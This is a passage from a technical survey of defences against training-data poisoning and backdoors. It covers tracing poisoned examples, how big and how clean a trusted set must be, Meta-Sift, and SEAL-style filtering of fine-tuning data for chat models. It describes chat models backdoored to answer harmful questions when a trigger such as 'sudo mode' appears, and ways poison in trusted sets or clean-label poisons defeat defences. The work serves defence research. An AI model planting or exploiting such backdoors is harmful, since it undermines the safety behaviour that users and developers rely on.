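Each example enters the regression as $1/p$ if it was in the subset and $-1/(1-p)$ if it was not, up to a constant. These values make the coefficients proportional to the AMEs. The regression is a LASSO, which sets most coefficients to zero, so it suits an attack in which only a few examples matter. To check for false alarms, Lin and colleagues add, for each example, a dummy variable that cannot have affected any model. They flag a real example only if its coefficient is clearly larger than those of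 the dummies.

*Precision* is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and *recall* is the share of poisoned examples that the method flags. In the version with 20 poisons, precision was 95% and recall was 59%. In the version with 50, precision was 97% and recall was 54%. On a clean-label attack with ten poisons, recall was 100%. When the same dataset contained three different triggers, with 20 poisoned images each, the method identified the right attack for each bad output with a precision of 96% to 97%.

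A recall of 54% leaves 23 of the 50 poisons in the data. In the random subsets, about half of the poisons were enough for the attack to work, so one round of deletion might not stop it. The defender would have to retrain, look for the bad output again and repeat the trace, as in FIT.

The drawback of this method is that it requires training many models. For $k$ poisons among $N$ examples, Lin and colleagues train $c\,k\log_2 N$ models, where $c$ ranged from 8 to 48 in their main tests. With 50 poisons and $c = 16$, that is about 12,500 models. Training one from scratch takes 108.5 seconds by their figures, so training all of them would take nearly 16 days on one processor. Starting each model from the fully trained one cut the time per model to 7.9 seconds. With 50% more models, this shortcut took about 41 hours in total and raised recall to 87%. In the version with 20 poisons, it found almost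 none of them until Lin and colleagues trained six times as many models.

The models don't depend on which output the defender wants to explain, so the defender can reuse them for many traces. But for 250 poisoned documents among ten million, even $c = 8$ would require about 46,500 pretraining runs, which rules the method out for pretraining.

Grouping the examples by origin makes tracing more practical. Lin and colleagues sorted the 1.2 million images of ImageNet into 5,025 sources by web address and put 100 poisoned images in five of them. They trained 739 models, each starting from the model trained on all the data, and found 78% of the poisoned sources with no false alarms. This works only if the attacker's examples come from a few sources, so it would not work for poisoned comments scattered over thousands of websites.

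### Changing the bad output and scoring it again

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, keep the influence function but compute it several times. They start with one image on which the attack has worked and score every training example against it. Next they give that image a random different label, blur, rotate or recolour it, and score every example again. For transformation $j$ and training example $i$, the change is

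$$\Delta_{ij} = \text{Infl}\bigl(z_i,\, g_j(z)\bigr) - \text{Infl}\bigl(z_i,\, z\bigr)$$

where $z$ is the affected image with the model's answer and $g_j(z)$ is the transformed version. The scores of poisoned examples fall under every transformation. Those of clean examples may fall under some, but usually not under all. The method therefore flags an example if its score drops by more than a threshold in all of the transformations, or in all but one or two.

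Changing the label lowers the score of an example that supported the attacker's answer, because that example counts against any other answer. It also lowers the scores of some clean examples from the attacker's class. In a BadNets attack on CIFAR-100, changing only the label finds nearly all the poisons, but with a precision of just 3%. Changing only the image finds half of them, with a precision of 8%. Changing both gives a recall of 97% and a precision of 37%, because few clean examples have scores that change the same way for every altered image.

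Li and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18, a modest-sized image classifier, with three attacks. They used BadNets, a clean-label attack on chosen images called Witches' Brew, and a third that spread a faint trained pattern over the whole image. The table compares their method with the ordinary use of EK-FAC, a refinement of the K-FAC approximation. All values are percentages except the number of poisons.

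| Dataset and attack | Poisons | EK-FAC precision | EK-FAC recall | Δ-Influence precision | Δ-Influence recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 500 | 2.8 | 67.1 | 17.6 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 500 | 2.9 | 100 | 13.3 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 500 | 0.8 | 17.4 | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 350 | 3.2 | 70.0 | 37.3 | 96.9 |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 125 | 0.9 | 96.8 | 2.9 | 100 |
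| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 125 | 0.4 | 47.2 | 2.1 | 62.4 |

After deletion and retraining, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six cases with Δ-Influence and in three of the six with EK-FAC. Precision was low throughout, meaning most of the deleted images were clean. For the faint pattern on CIFAR-10, a precision of 13.3% implies that Δ-Influence removed about 3,800 images to catch 500 poisoned ones. EK-FAC would have removed about 17,000, over a third of the dataset. CIFAR-10 is large enough to lose 3,300 clean images, but a small fine-tuning set might not be usable after losses at that rate.

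On CIFAR-10, the method found only one in five of the Witches' Brew poisons, but deleting those (and the clean images flagged with them) brought the attack success rate to zero. When Li and colleagues instead deleted the four fifths that the method had missed, the attack still worked every time, so most of the poisons evidently did nothing. With the faint pattern, by contrast, the defence had to find nearly every poison. A defender therefore can't judge a trace by its recall alone, and has to retrain the model and test whether the attack still works.

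Li and colleagues chose every method's threshold to give the best balance of detection and false alarms on a validation set. A real defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned and can't tune a threshold that way, so the precision figures are probably optimistic. The lead over EK-FAC should be more reliable, because EK-FAC's threshold was tuned the same way.

Tracing is more precise with more than one bad output. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger pictures, precision for BadNets was 49% with one triggered image and 67% with five, and using ten added almost nothing. Some of the benefit comes from the voting rather than the transformations. When Li and colleagues required plain EK-FAC scores to be high for all ten triggered images, the method's precision rose from 27% to 49%.

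A defender who has a poisoned training example can start from it instead of from a bad output, but this does not always work. Against Witches' Brew, it worked on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it found 8% of the poisons and left the attack success rate at 100%. The poisons jointly cause the bad output, but any two of them may be largely unrelated.

The scoring took about half an hour on one A100 graphics processor for Witches' Brew on Imagenette, so retraining may well take longer than the trace. Li and colleagues also tried five ways of removing the flagged examples' effect. CF, an approximate method that avoids full retraining, did about as well as retraining from scratch. SCRUB and SSD also removed the attack but reduced accuracy much more, because so many of the flagged examples were clean. BadT did not remove the attack.

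### Language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report the most discouraging results in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, to refuse harmful questions unless the question ended in a trigger such as "sudo mode". Their datasets contained one, three or five triggers. They then checked whether the highest-scoring training example for a triggered harmful answer contained the same trigger.

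They compared four scores. Three use gradients: the plain dot product, the iterative solver that Koh and Liang used, and DataInf, which inverts a matrix for each example and averages the results. The fourth compares the model's internal representation of the bad input, taken at the last token of the final layer, with its representation of each training example. The table gives the percentage of top-ranked examples that were correct. The last column gives the percentage expected from random picks, assuming that the refusals without a trigger form one more group of equal size, as the description of the data suggests.

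| Triggers | Gradient scores, Llama-2 | Gradient scores, Mistral | Similarity, both models | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72–73 | 79–82 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 33–52 | 31–39 | 100 | 25 |
| 5 | 26–43 | 16–20 | 96–100 | 17 |

Li, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the gradient scores do well with one trigger and get worse with more. But part of the decline occurs because a correct match by chance is less likely when there are more groups. The score for one trigger is also less impressive when half of the training examples carry it. With five triggers, the gradient scores for Mistral are no better than guessing.

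The test somewhat overstates how well similarity works, because all the triggers were fixed phrases at the end of the question, close to the position where the description is taken. A defender who saw "sudo mode" in the bad input could also have searched the training data for those words. A trigger based on style or meaning would be a harder test.

Another experiment used no trigger and mixed 20 harmful examples with benign ones. With 20 benign examples, the gradient scores ranked a harmful example first for 83% to 95% of the harmful answers. With 230 benign examples, this fell to between 0.1% and 7.3% on Llama-2, below the 8% expected by chance, and to between 10% and 21% on Mistral. Similarity still ranked a harmful example first at least 96% of the time, but its top 20 contained only about ten of the 20 harmful examples for Llama-2 and about three for Mistral. This ranking can show an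 investigator where to look, but deleting the top 20 would leave half or more of the harmful examples in place and remove benign examples too.

Li, Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for the failure of the gradient scores:

- The damping constant swamps the Hessian, which leaves little more than the plain dot product.
- Fine-tuning has no clear point of convergence, and the scores were unstable from one saved model to the next.
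- The size of a change in the parameters says little about a change in behaviour.

The results partly support the first reason. On Mistral, Koh and Liang's solver and the plain dot product gave almost identical results, as expected if the Hessian had dropped out of the calculation. On Llama-2 they mostly agreed, but with 20 harmful and 60 benign examples, the solver ranked a harmful example first 41% of the time, compared with 29% for the dot product. Li, Zhao and colleagues' proof is weaker, because it holds only if the curvature is small compared with the added constant in every direction, and having few curved directions doesn't guarantee that.

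The third reason doesn't seem to explain much. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on benign data and on harmful data moved its parameters the same distance, about 0.13, but the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 0.2 percentage points with the benign data and 91 with the harmful data. An influence score depends on the direction of the movement as well as its length, so it is meant to distinguish between steps of equal length that have very different effects on the loss for a harmful answer.

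The three gradient scores were not renormalised, and each used the model at only one point in training. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that both choices hurt. Their near-perfect result on RoBERTa, with far less poison, suggests that text itself isn't the obstacle, although a sentiment classifier with 125 million parameters is a much simpler case than a chat model with seven billion. Low loss is also a plausible explanation in the chat models, because Li, Zhao and colleagues trained on the mixed harmful and benign data for up to 50 passes, and a model can fit 20 harmful answers very closely in that time.

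## The trusted set: size, coverage and purity

A defender with no bad output to trace needs the trusted set to separate harmful training examples from useful ones, because the training data alone isn't always enough. For example, if a training set holds the values 1, 1, 9 and 9, and an attacker supplied one of the pairs, the defender can't tell from these numbers which pair is the poison. A single trusted value of 1 would show that it is the 9s.

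### What a few verified examples make possible

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, turned this observation into a theory, the *semi-verified model*. The learner has $n$ data points. A share $\alpha$ of them, possibly a minority, are real, meaning they were drawn independently from the distribution the learner cares about. The attacker can choose the rest arbitrarily, after studying the real points. The learner also has $k$ verified points from the real distribution.

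Learning then takes two stages. The first uses only the untrusted data. Bad points that resemble the real ones can't move the answer far, while those that differ a lot form separate clusters. For losses that curve upwards strongly enough, this leaves about $1/\alpha$ candidate answers, at least one of which is close to right. The second stage uses the verified points to choose between the candidates, which takes only about $\log m$ verified points for $m$ candidates.

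The main theorem covers any convex loss, which is a loss with no false minima, and parameters $w$ of length at most $r$. Let $\bar f(w)$ be the average loss on the real distribution, $w^*$ the best parameters, and $S$ a measure of how widely the gradients of the real examples spread around their average. From the untrusted data alone, the learner can compute a small ellipsoid of parameters, and some $w$ in it satisfies

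$$\bar f(w) - \bar f(w^*) \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{S\,r}{\sqrt{\alpha}}\right)$$

Often, one verified point is then enough to find parameters about this good. The proof of that step assumes that each loss depends on the data only through the product $w^\top x$, that the loss isn't too steep, and that extreme data points are rare. Without the ellipsoid, the factor $1/\sqrt\alpha$ would become $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $d = 10{,}000$, the factor would be 100 instead of about 3.

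These results don't apply directly to repair with a validation gradient. They come from an algorithm that gives every data point its own parameters and removes outliers, and they require a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Even for linear classification, Charikar and colleagues call their bound essentially vacuous. It is a constant divided by $\sqrt\alpha$, while a classifier that gives both classes equal probability already has a loss of only $\log 2$, about 0.69. The bound also stays above zero when almost all the data are real, so it is little help against 250 poisoned documents among ten million. It limits only the average loss on the real distribution, where no input contains a trigger, so a backdoor could survive.

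*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) improves the accuracy for one simple problem, estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution. Earlier methods produced a list whose best candidate could still be far from the true mean, however many verified points were used to choose from it. The new method produces a longer list that contains an answer within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Picking out that answer takes about $\log^2(1/\alpha)/\varepsilon^4$ verified points, whatever the dimension $d$, whereas estimating the mean from verified points alone would take about $d/\varepsilon^2$. But the amount of untrusted data needed grows extremely fast as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

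### How many trusted examples a defence needs

Practical defences assume trusted sets of very different sizes. The table combines figures from two papers. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) collected its figures from earlier work, and *GARD* (2026) compares ways of repairing CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

| Defence | Purpose | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Find poisoned images | 100 |
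| Meta-Weight-Net | Weight training examples | 100 (1,000 in its original tests on CIFAR) |
| MNTD | Recognise backdoored models | 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse, I-BAU | Remove a backdoor from a model | 1,000 |
| De-Pois | Find poisoned examples | 20% of the data, or 10,000 images on CIFAR-10 |
| GARD | Remove a backdoor from CLIP | 20,000 |
| InverTune | Remove a backdoor from CLIP | 50,000 |
| CleanCLIP, PAR | Remove a backdoor from CLIP | 500,000 |

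Part of the difference comes from how a defence uses the trusted examples. A defence that trains the model on them needs enough for the model to learn from, while one that uses a validation gradient needs only enough to get the gradient's direction right. In Ren and colleagues' test with 40% of the labels changed to a single class, their method lost only about two percentage points of accuracy with 15 trusted images, and it gained nothing from having more than 100. Fine-tuning an ordinary model on the trusted images worked much worse with 15 and caught up at around 1,000. A model trained only on 100 trusted images reached 15.9% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

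A rough calculation shows why so few trusted examples can be enough. A training example's score is an average over the trusted set. Suppose a wrong label has an average effect of 0.5 on the individual trusted examples, with a standard deviation of 1. The average over $m$ trusted examples has a standard error of $1/\sqrt m$, so with 16 of them the effect is two standard errors from zero. A weaker effect of 0.05, such as a backdoor might have on clean inputs, would need 1,600 to reach the same threshold. The result with 15 images is therefore no reason to expect 15 to be enough against a backdoor.

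When the trusted set is too small, defences that modify a trained model either leave the backdoor in place or remove it but damage the model. In the tests in *NT-ML* (2025), several defences that had clean data equal to 1% of the training set left attack success rates of around 80%. The method in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) brought the attack success rate to nearly zero with 1% of the data, but accuracy on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, fell from 94% to 70%. With 5% of the data, the method did almost as well as with 10%. De-Pois declines more gradually, with accuracy dropping from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as its trusted share shrinks from 20% to 0.5%.

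Choosing between finished models takes far fewer examples, as the theory suggests. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) builds several candidate models and uses clean examples to select one. On two-class film reviews, 20 examples per class were enough to select models with low attack success rates.

### Gaps in coverage

A large trusted set can still make good training examples look harmful if it leaves out a class. For example, suppose a model ignores its input and gives cat, dog and frog a probability of 1/3 each. With the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the three class scores is the vector of probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the label, so a correctly labelled frog has the gradient $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, -\tfrac23)$. If the trusted set has equal numbers of cats and dogs but no frogs, its average gradient is $(-\tfrac16, -\tfrac16,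 \tfrac13)$. The dot product of these gradients is $-\tfrac13$, so the frog looks harmful. If the same picture is wrongly labelled "cat", the dot product is $+\tfrac16$ and the picture looks helpful. When the trusted set has as many frogs as cats and dogs, its average gradient is zero, so both dot products are zero too.

Real networks use their inputs, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. In Ren and colleagues' derivation for a simple network, the one-step score is a sum over layers, and each term is the product of two similarities between a training example and a trusted one. The first is between their inputs to the layer, and the second is between their gradients there. A clean example that resembles nothing in the trusted set therefore scores close to zero, and a method that keeps only helpful examples may drop it. *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*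 (2024) treats the trusted set as a target, because reweighting pulls the model towards what that set contains.

This pull is useful when the training data are imbalanced. Ren and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s, with 9s outnumbering 4s by up to 200 to 1. A balanced trusted set of ten images kept the increase in the error rate to around 2%, while the usual methods for handling class imbalance did far worse.

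Random sampling is a poor way to get that balance. In a dataset with 100 classes of equal size, 100 images chosen at random will miss about 37 classes on average. A defender should instead take a fixed number from each class. Han and colleagues, whose method can work with 22 verified examples, found that how the clean examples were spread across classes mattered more than how many there were. *Maximising the Utility of Validation Sets for Imbalanced Noisy-label Meta-learning* (2022) searches for a balanced set that also contains, for every clean training example, at least one trusted example that raises its weight.

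Language-model data have no short list of classes, so gaps in the trusted set's coverage are harder to notice. If every trusted conversation contains a helpful answer, a training example with a justified refusal may push the model away from all of them and look harmful. If the trusted set contains only safety examples, ordinary helpful answers may look harmful instead.

A missing class matters less to a defence that doesn't score training examples. When *GARD*'s defence trained a backdoored model without the 20 trusted images from the attacker's target class, the attack success rate was 0.03%, compared with 0.82% with the full trusted set. Clean accuracy fell by one percentage point.

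### Overfitting to the trusted set

The weights usually far outnumber the trusted examples. With 50,000 weights and 100 trusted images, the optimiser can find weights that suit those images for accidental reasons, such as a shared background. The loss on the trusted set then keeps falling while the model gets worse on other clean inputs. Ren and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, their method never raises the trusted loss at any step, but the proof doesn't cover inputs outside the trusted set.

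A defender can detect this kind of overfitting with a second trusted set that plays no part in choosing the weights. The hyper-cleaning experiments in *qNBO* (2025) use one set of clean images to tune the weights of 50,000 training images and keep another separate. If the loss on the second set starts to rise while the loss on the first still falls, it's time to stop. Ren and colleagues monitored training with a set of 5,000 images that had the same label errors as the training data, which takes less work because nobody has to check them. This is risky when the data may contain a backdoor, because poisoned examples in the monitoring set would make a model that has learned the backdoor look better.

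Even if the weights are right at first, continued training can spoil them. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed reweighting for very wide networks with two classes. Let $e$ be the prediction minus the label, and let $K$ measure how similarly the network treats two inputs. To a first approximation, each update changes the weight of training example $i$ in proportion to

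$$e_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} K(x_i, v_j)\, e_{v_j}$$

Early in training the errors are large, and the weights of wrongly labelled examples drop to 0 while those of correctly labelled ones rise to 1. The weights stay there until the network fits the trusted set. Every $e_{v_j}$ is then close to zero, as is the sum, and small approximation errors determine which way the weights move, so wrong labels can regain influence. This drift was slight and slow in a test on two kinds of MNIST digit, and a defender can avoid it by freezing the weights when the trusted loss levels off. The theory also assumes that, apart from a constant shift, inputs of the same class have positive similarity and inputs of different classes have negative similarity. A clean-label attack is designed to undermine this assumption.

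### Poison in the trusted set

If poisoned data gets into the trusted set, a defence may protect the attack. Zeng and colleagues measured this for five defences. In the first two rows of the table, random guessing would score 50.

| Defence | Measure | Clean trusted set | Poison in the trusted set | Result with poison | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Share of poison found (%) | 99.95 | 1 of 100 | 3.1 | – |
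| MNTD | Ranking quality (AUC, %) | 99.9 | 10 of 1,000 | 62.8 | – |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success rate (%) | 18.8 | 30 of 1,000 | 62.7 | 97.4 |
| I-BAU | Attack success rate (%) | 12.6 | 8 of 1,000 | 81.8 | 97.4 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | Test accuracy (%) | 91.2 | 20 of 100 | 81.8 | 70.0 |

Zeng and colleagues summarise these results as showing that performance deteriorates dramatically with less than 1% of poison. Only the I-BAU test used less than 1%. The detector and MNTD were tested with exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse with 3%, and Meta-Weight-Net with 20%.

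Meta-Weight-Net is the only defence in the table that weights training examples by a validation gradient, and it was the most robust. It was still 12 percentage points better than no defence when a fifth of its trusted labels were wrong. But those errors were random, so they partly cancel one another, unlike examples poisoned by a single attack.

In the four-point backdoor model with the penalty on $b$, a clean trusted item gives the poison's weight a derivative of +0.07, while a trusted item with the trigger and the attacker's label gives it −2.31. It takes 33 clean items to cancel one poisoned item, so once about 3% of the trusted set is poisoned, increasing the poison's weight starts to lower the validation loss.

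A defence that trains the model on the trusted set can be far more sensitive to poisoned examples in that set. *GARD* reports that adding one poisoned image to its 20,000 clean ones raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 19%. Adding two raised it to 69%, and adding 20 raised it to 99%. Clean accuracy stayed between 60% and 61%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the poisoning.

The risk of contaminating the trusted set depends on how common the poison is in the source. If 250 of ten million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 2.5% chance of containing one, even if nobody checks it. For a sample of 20,000, the chance is about 39%. In a fine-tuning set with 5% poison, a random 1,000 examples would contain about 50 poisoned ones, and the defender would have to find them.

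### What human checkers miss

Zeng and colleagues tested manual checking of examples with 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% poisoned by a different attack, and gave every set to three annotators. Each annotator saw every image in one set with its label, and judged whether the image was clean and matched the label.

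| Type of attack | Attacks tested | Share of poison missed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Altered inputs and wrong labels | 10 | 10.8% |
| Altered inputs, correct labels | 5 | over 86% |

The annotators flagged under 14% of the clean-label poisons, only slightly more than the roughly 9% of clean images they flagged by mistake. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether people would do better with sharper ones.

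If 5% of a source is poisoned, with wrong labels as well as altered inputs, these rates mean that about 0.6% of the examples that pass the check are still poisoned. That is six in 1,000, close to the eight that defeated I-BAU. If the labels are correct, about 4.7% are, so the check achieves almost nothing. A second annotator helps only by noticing what the first one missed, which is unlikely when the alteration is nearly invisible.

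Zeng and colleagues used five simple automatic filters to pick 100 likely clean images from each CIFAR-10 class. Each filter did worse than random selection against at least one of four attacks. In the worst case, a filter based on distance from a reconstructed class centre chose only poisoned images from the attacked class.

### Finding a clean subset with Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues' Meta-Sift, the two-way split from the discussion of backdoors, can also supply a trusted set. Every example gets a value $v_i$ between 0 and 1, and a high value places it in the training part:

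$$\max_{v}\; \sum_i (1-v_i)\,\ell\bigl(z_i;\theta^*(v)\bigr), \qquad \theta^*(v) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i v_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

An exact solution would require training on every possible subset, so the method uses an approximation:

1. Train a classifier for one pass over all the data, with every $v_i$ equal to 1.
2. Make a second pass, in which a small network turns each example's loss into a value $v_i$. For every batch, adjust this network to raise the outer sum, using gradients from only some of the classifier's layers to save time, and then update the classifier with the new values.
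3. Repeat the first two steps with five different random seeds.
4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur each image, score it with all five results, and average the scores.
5. Keep the images with the highest averages in each class.

The second pass is deliberately short because the approximate objective doesn't force most of the data to stay in the training part. After one pass, most values are still high. The altered copies in the fourth step help because predictions for clean images tend to stay the same under such changes. On CIFAR-10 with a BadNets attack, Meta-Sift could select about 5,200 images without including any poisoned ones, but only 280 when it skipped the random changes.

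When set to select 1,000 images, Meta-Sift chose no poisoned ones in any of the attack settings on four image datasets, even with 40% of the images poisoned in the tests on CIFAR-10. With a set selected by Meta-Sift, I-BAU reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack on traffic signs to 10.7%. The rate was 12.6% with a random clean set and stayed at 96.6% with a random sample of the poisoned data. Meta-Weight-Net also did about as well with the selected images as with images known to be clean.

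The method reliably selects only about 5% of a dataset, which is enough for a trusted set but too little to train a good model. When half of the examples were poisoned, its selections still contained between a quarter and two thirds as much poison as random ones. Zeng and colleagues tested the method only on image classifiers.

They also tried to fool Meta-Sift by adding noise that made the poisoned images easier to fit, but it still selected only clean images. In four of the six tests, however, the noise left the attack's success rate below 50%, so the evidence comes mainly from the two BadNets tests, in which the attack still worked about 90% of the time. The researchers describe designing a better attack of this kind as an open question.

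Selecting for purity can also hurt coverage. Images that keep a high score under cropping and blurring are probably typical of their class, so the trusted set may contain nothing similar to unusual clean examples. *Maximising the Utility of Validation Sets* likewise notes that examples with small gradients are more likely to be clean but less informative.

Other methods take their validation data from the untrusted set. *Deep Bilevel Learning* (2018) used some training batches to validate others, and the share it set aside made little difference to accuracy. This can reduce overfitting, but a poisoned validation batch would favor poisoned examples in the training batches. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) first uses CLIP to separate likely clean images from suspect ones, so the defender must be able to trust CLIP.

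### Where trusted data come from

A defender has the most control over new examples it collects itself, such as photographs from its own cameras or answers written by its own staff, because the attacker never had access to them. The drawback is coverage, since a small team can't easily reproduce the variety of a web-scale dataset.

A defender can also take trusted data from a source that the attacker probably didn't reach. The attacks on CLIP in *GARD* used web images with captions or a small set of labelled photographs, while the trusted images came from ImageNet. This worked for repairing a model, but a validation gradient computed on data from another source would favour training examples that resemble that source.

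Provenance records narrow down what needs checking by showing where an example came from, when it was collected and who has changed it since. A checksum recorded at collection reveals later changes, including new content served from an expired web domain. The checksum can't show that the example was clean when it was collected, so the defender still has to trust whoever supplied it.

The work of expert checking grows in proportion to the number of examples, as Han and colleagues point out. If a careful check takes one minute, 100 examples take under two hours, 1,000 about 17 hours, and the 10,000 images that De-Pois assumes about 167 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. A medical scan or a long answer from a language model would take longer to check. Quick inspection misses most clean-label poisons, so a few examples whose origin has been thoroughly investigated may be more useful than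 thousands that someone has only looked at.

The defender can easily produce synthetic examples for any class or behaviour that is missing. For example, *GARD* generated its captions by putting each image's class name into a fixed phrase. If a generative model writes the examples instead, any mistakes or poison in that model can enter the trusted set, and the examples may be less varied than real data.

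An investigation can also uncover poisoned examples, and Han and colleagues argue that defences waste information when they keep only the clean ones. An example with a trigger and a wrong label becomes valuable for the validation gradient once the defender corrects the label, as in the four-point model. A clean-label poison already has the right label, so adding it to the trusted set wouldn't help in this way and might make similar poisons look helpful.

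## Choosing fine-tuning data for language models by bilevel optimisation

A company that lets customers fine-tune its chat model already has good trusted examples in the risky prompts and safe answers it used to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The suspect data are the customer's examples, some of which may teach the model to comply with such requests. The company can use the validation gradient to find those that would make the safe answers less likely.

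This differs from cleaning an image dataset in two ways. First, the model gives safe answers before fine-tuning starts, so the loss on the trusted set is already low and the aim is to stop it rising. Second, most of the customer's examples have little to do with safety. A meeting summary, for example, neither helps nor hurts refusals, so it scores near zero. A defender who kept only examples with clearly helpful scores might be left with little besides refusals, so removing only the worst examples makes more sense.

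### How SEAL ranks the examples

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, built a method for this setting. It gives each fine-tuning example $z_i$ an adjustable number $\omega_i$ and turns the numbers into weights with the softmax function:

$$\min_\omega\; V(\theta^*(\omega)), \qquad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell(z_i;\theta), \qquad \sigma_i(\omega) = \frac{e^{\omega_i}}{\sum_k e^{\omega_k}}$$

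$V$ is the average loss on the safe set, and $\ell$ is the average loss per token of the answer. The weights add up to 1, so they can be used to rank the examples against one another but not to reject them all. With three examples and equal numbers, each weight is 0.33. Lowering one number by 1 reduces that example's weight to 0.16 and raises the other two to 0.42 each.

SEAL avoids second derivatives with the same kind of penalty as ScaleBiO, the method that learned weights for whole data sources. Writing $L(\theta,\omega)$ for the weighted fine-tuning loss, the problem becomes

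$$\min_{\omega,\,\theta}\;\max_u\;\; (1-\gamma)\,V(\theta) + \gamma\,\bigl[L(\theta,\omega) - L(u,\omega)\bigr]$$

Dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives ScaleBiO's formula with $\alpha = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Start two copies of the safety-trained model, with parameters $\theta$ and $u$.
2. Draw one safe example and one fine-tuning example. Update $\theta$ on both, with weight $1-\gamma$ on the safe one, and update $u$ on the fine-tuning example only.
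3. Lower $\omega_i$ if $\theta$ fits the fine-tuning example worse than $u$ does, and raise it if $\theta$ fits it better.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for a few passes over the data, increasing $\gamma$ after each pass.
5. Keep a fixed share of the examples, those with the highest $\omega_i$, and fine-tune the original model on them.

A softmax weight is never exactly zero, and a large model may eventually fit an example no matter how small its weight is. The cut in the last step avoids this problem.

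By default, Shen and colleagues left out the second copy to save computation. They reason that a large model could fit every fine-tuning example almost perfectly, so $L(u,\omega)$ is close to zero whatever the weights. Each example is then ranked down in proportion to its loss under $\theta$ alone. This penalises unusual but harmless answers, such as poems, which have a high loss under both copies. Subtracting one loss from the other would have cancelled most of that loss.

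The penalty was also very weak. In the test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, $\gamma$ started at 0 and rose by 0.03 per pass for three passes, so $\alpha$ never exceeded about 0.1, while ScaleBiO used 10 and 100. The model that ranked the examples therefore learned mostly from the safe set. SEAL probably comes close to scoring each example by how well a model trained on the safe set predicts it, which is simpler than solving the bilevel problem.

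### SEAL's results and their cost

For the main tests, Shen and colleagues made a fine-tuning set called RedOrca. It combines 90,000 ordinary instructions from SlimOrca, a public dataset, with 22,000 potentially unsafe conversations that Anthropic collected while trying to get harmful answers from its models. The safe set was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca. These are general instructions with good answers, so the outer loss didn't directly measure whether the model still refused risky prompts.

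SEAL kept the top 80% of RedOrca. Shen and colleagues compared this selection with a random 80% and with DSIR, which picks examples whose word patterns resemble the safe set. A third baseline, SafeInstr, removes nothing and adds safety examples equal to 2% to 3% of the fine-tuning data. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all of RedOrca, so a win rate of 50 means a tie. HH is Anthropic's test of helpful and harmless conversation, and HEx-PHI is a set of harmful requests.

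| | Llama-3-8B, HH | Llama-3-8B, SlimOrca | Llama-3-8B, HEx-PHI | Merlinite-7B, HH | Merlinite-7B, SlimOrca | Merlinite-7B, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 50.8 | 50.8 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| DSIR | 57.6 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| SafeInstr | 58.0 | 54.2 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 53.6 | 62.9 |
| SEAL | 60.2 | 53.9 | 69.3 | 76.7 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| SEAL and SafeInstr | 67.2 | 53.9 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 53.8 | 64.9 |

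SEAL clearly beat random selection on both safety tests for these two models. On the smaller Pythia-2.8B, it beat random selection on HH but scored slightly lower on HEx-PHI, 54.5 against 55.5. Win rates are relative, so they don't measure how many harmful requests a model answered.

The test was easier than a real case in two ways. The potentially unsafe conversations made up 19.6% of RedOrca, almost exactly the 20% that SEAL removed, but a defender wouldn't know that share in advance. The harmless part of RedOrca also came from the same source as the safe set, so a method could rank conversations well by recognising their source. DSIR can do this too, so its lower safety scores suggest that SEAL learned something beyond word patterns.

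Training the ranker takes about as long as the fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues trained the ranker using a smaller model, either Pythia-2.8B or Phi-3-Mini with 3.8 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned Merlinite-7B on the selected data. The table gives hours on A6000 graphics processors and the gain in win rate, in percentage points, over fine-tuning on all the data.

| Data kept | Ranking | Fine-tuning | Gain in safety | Gain on SlimOrca |
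|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 16 h | – | – |
| Random 80% | – | 13 h | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| SEAL 80%, Pythia | 14 h | 13 h | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| SEAL 80%, Phi-3 | 20 h | 13 h | 19.1 | 5.8 |
| Random 20% | – | 3 h | 15.2 | 2.9 |
| SEAL 20%, Pythia | 14 h | 3 h | 14.5 | 4.7 |
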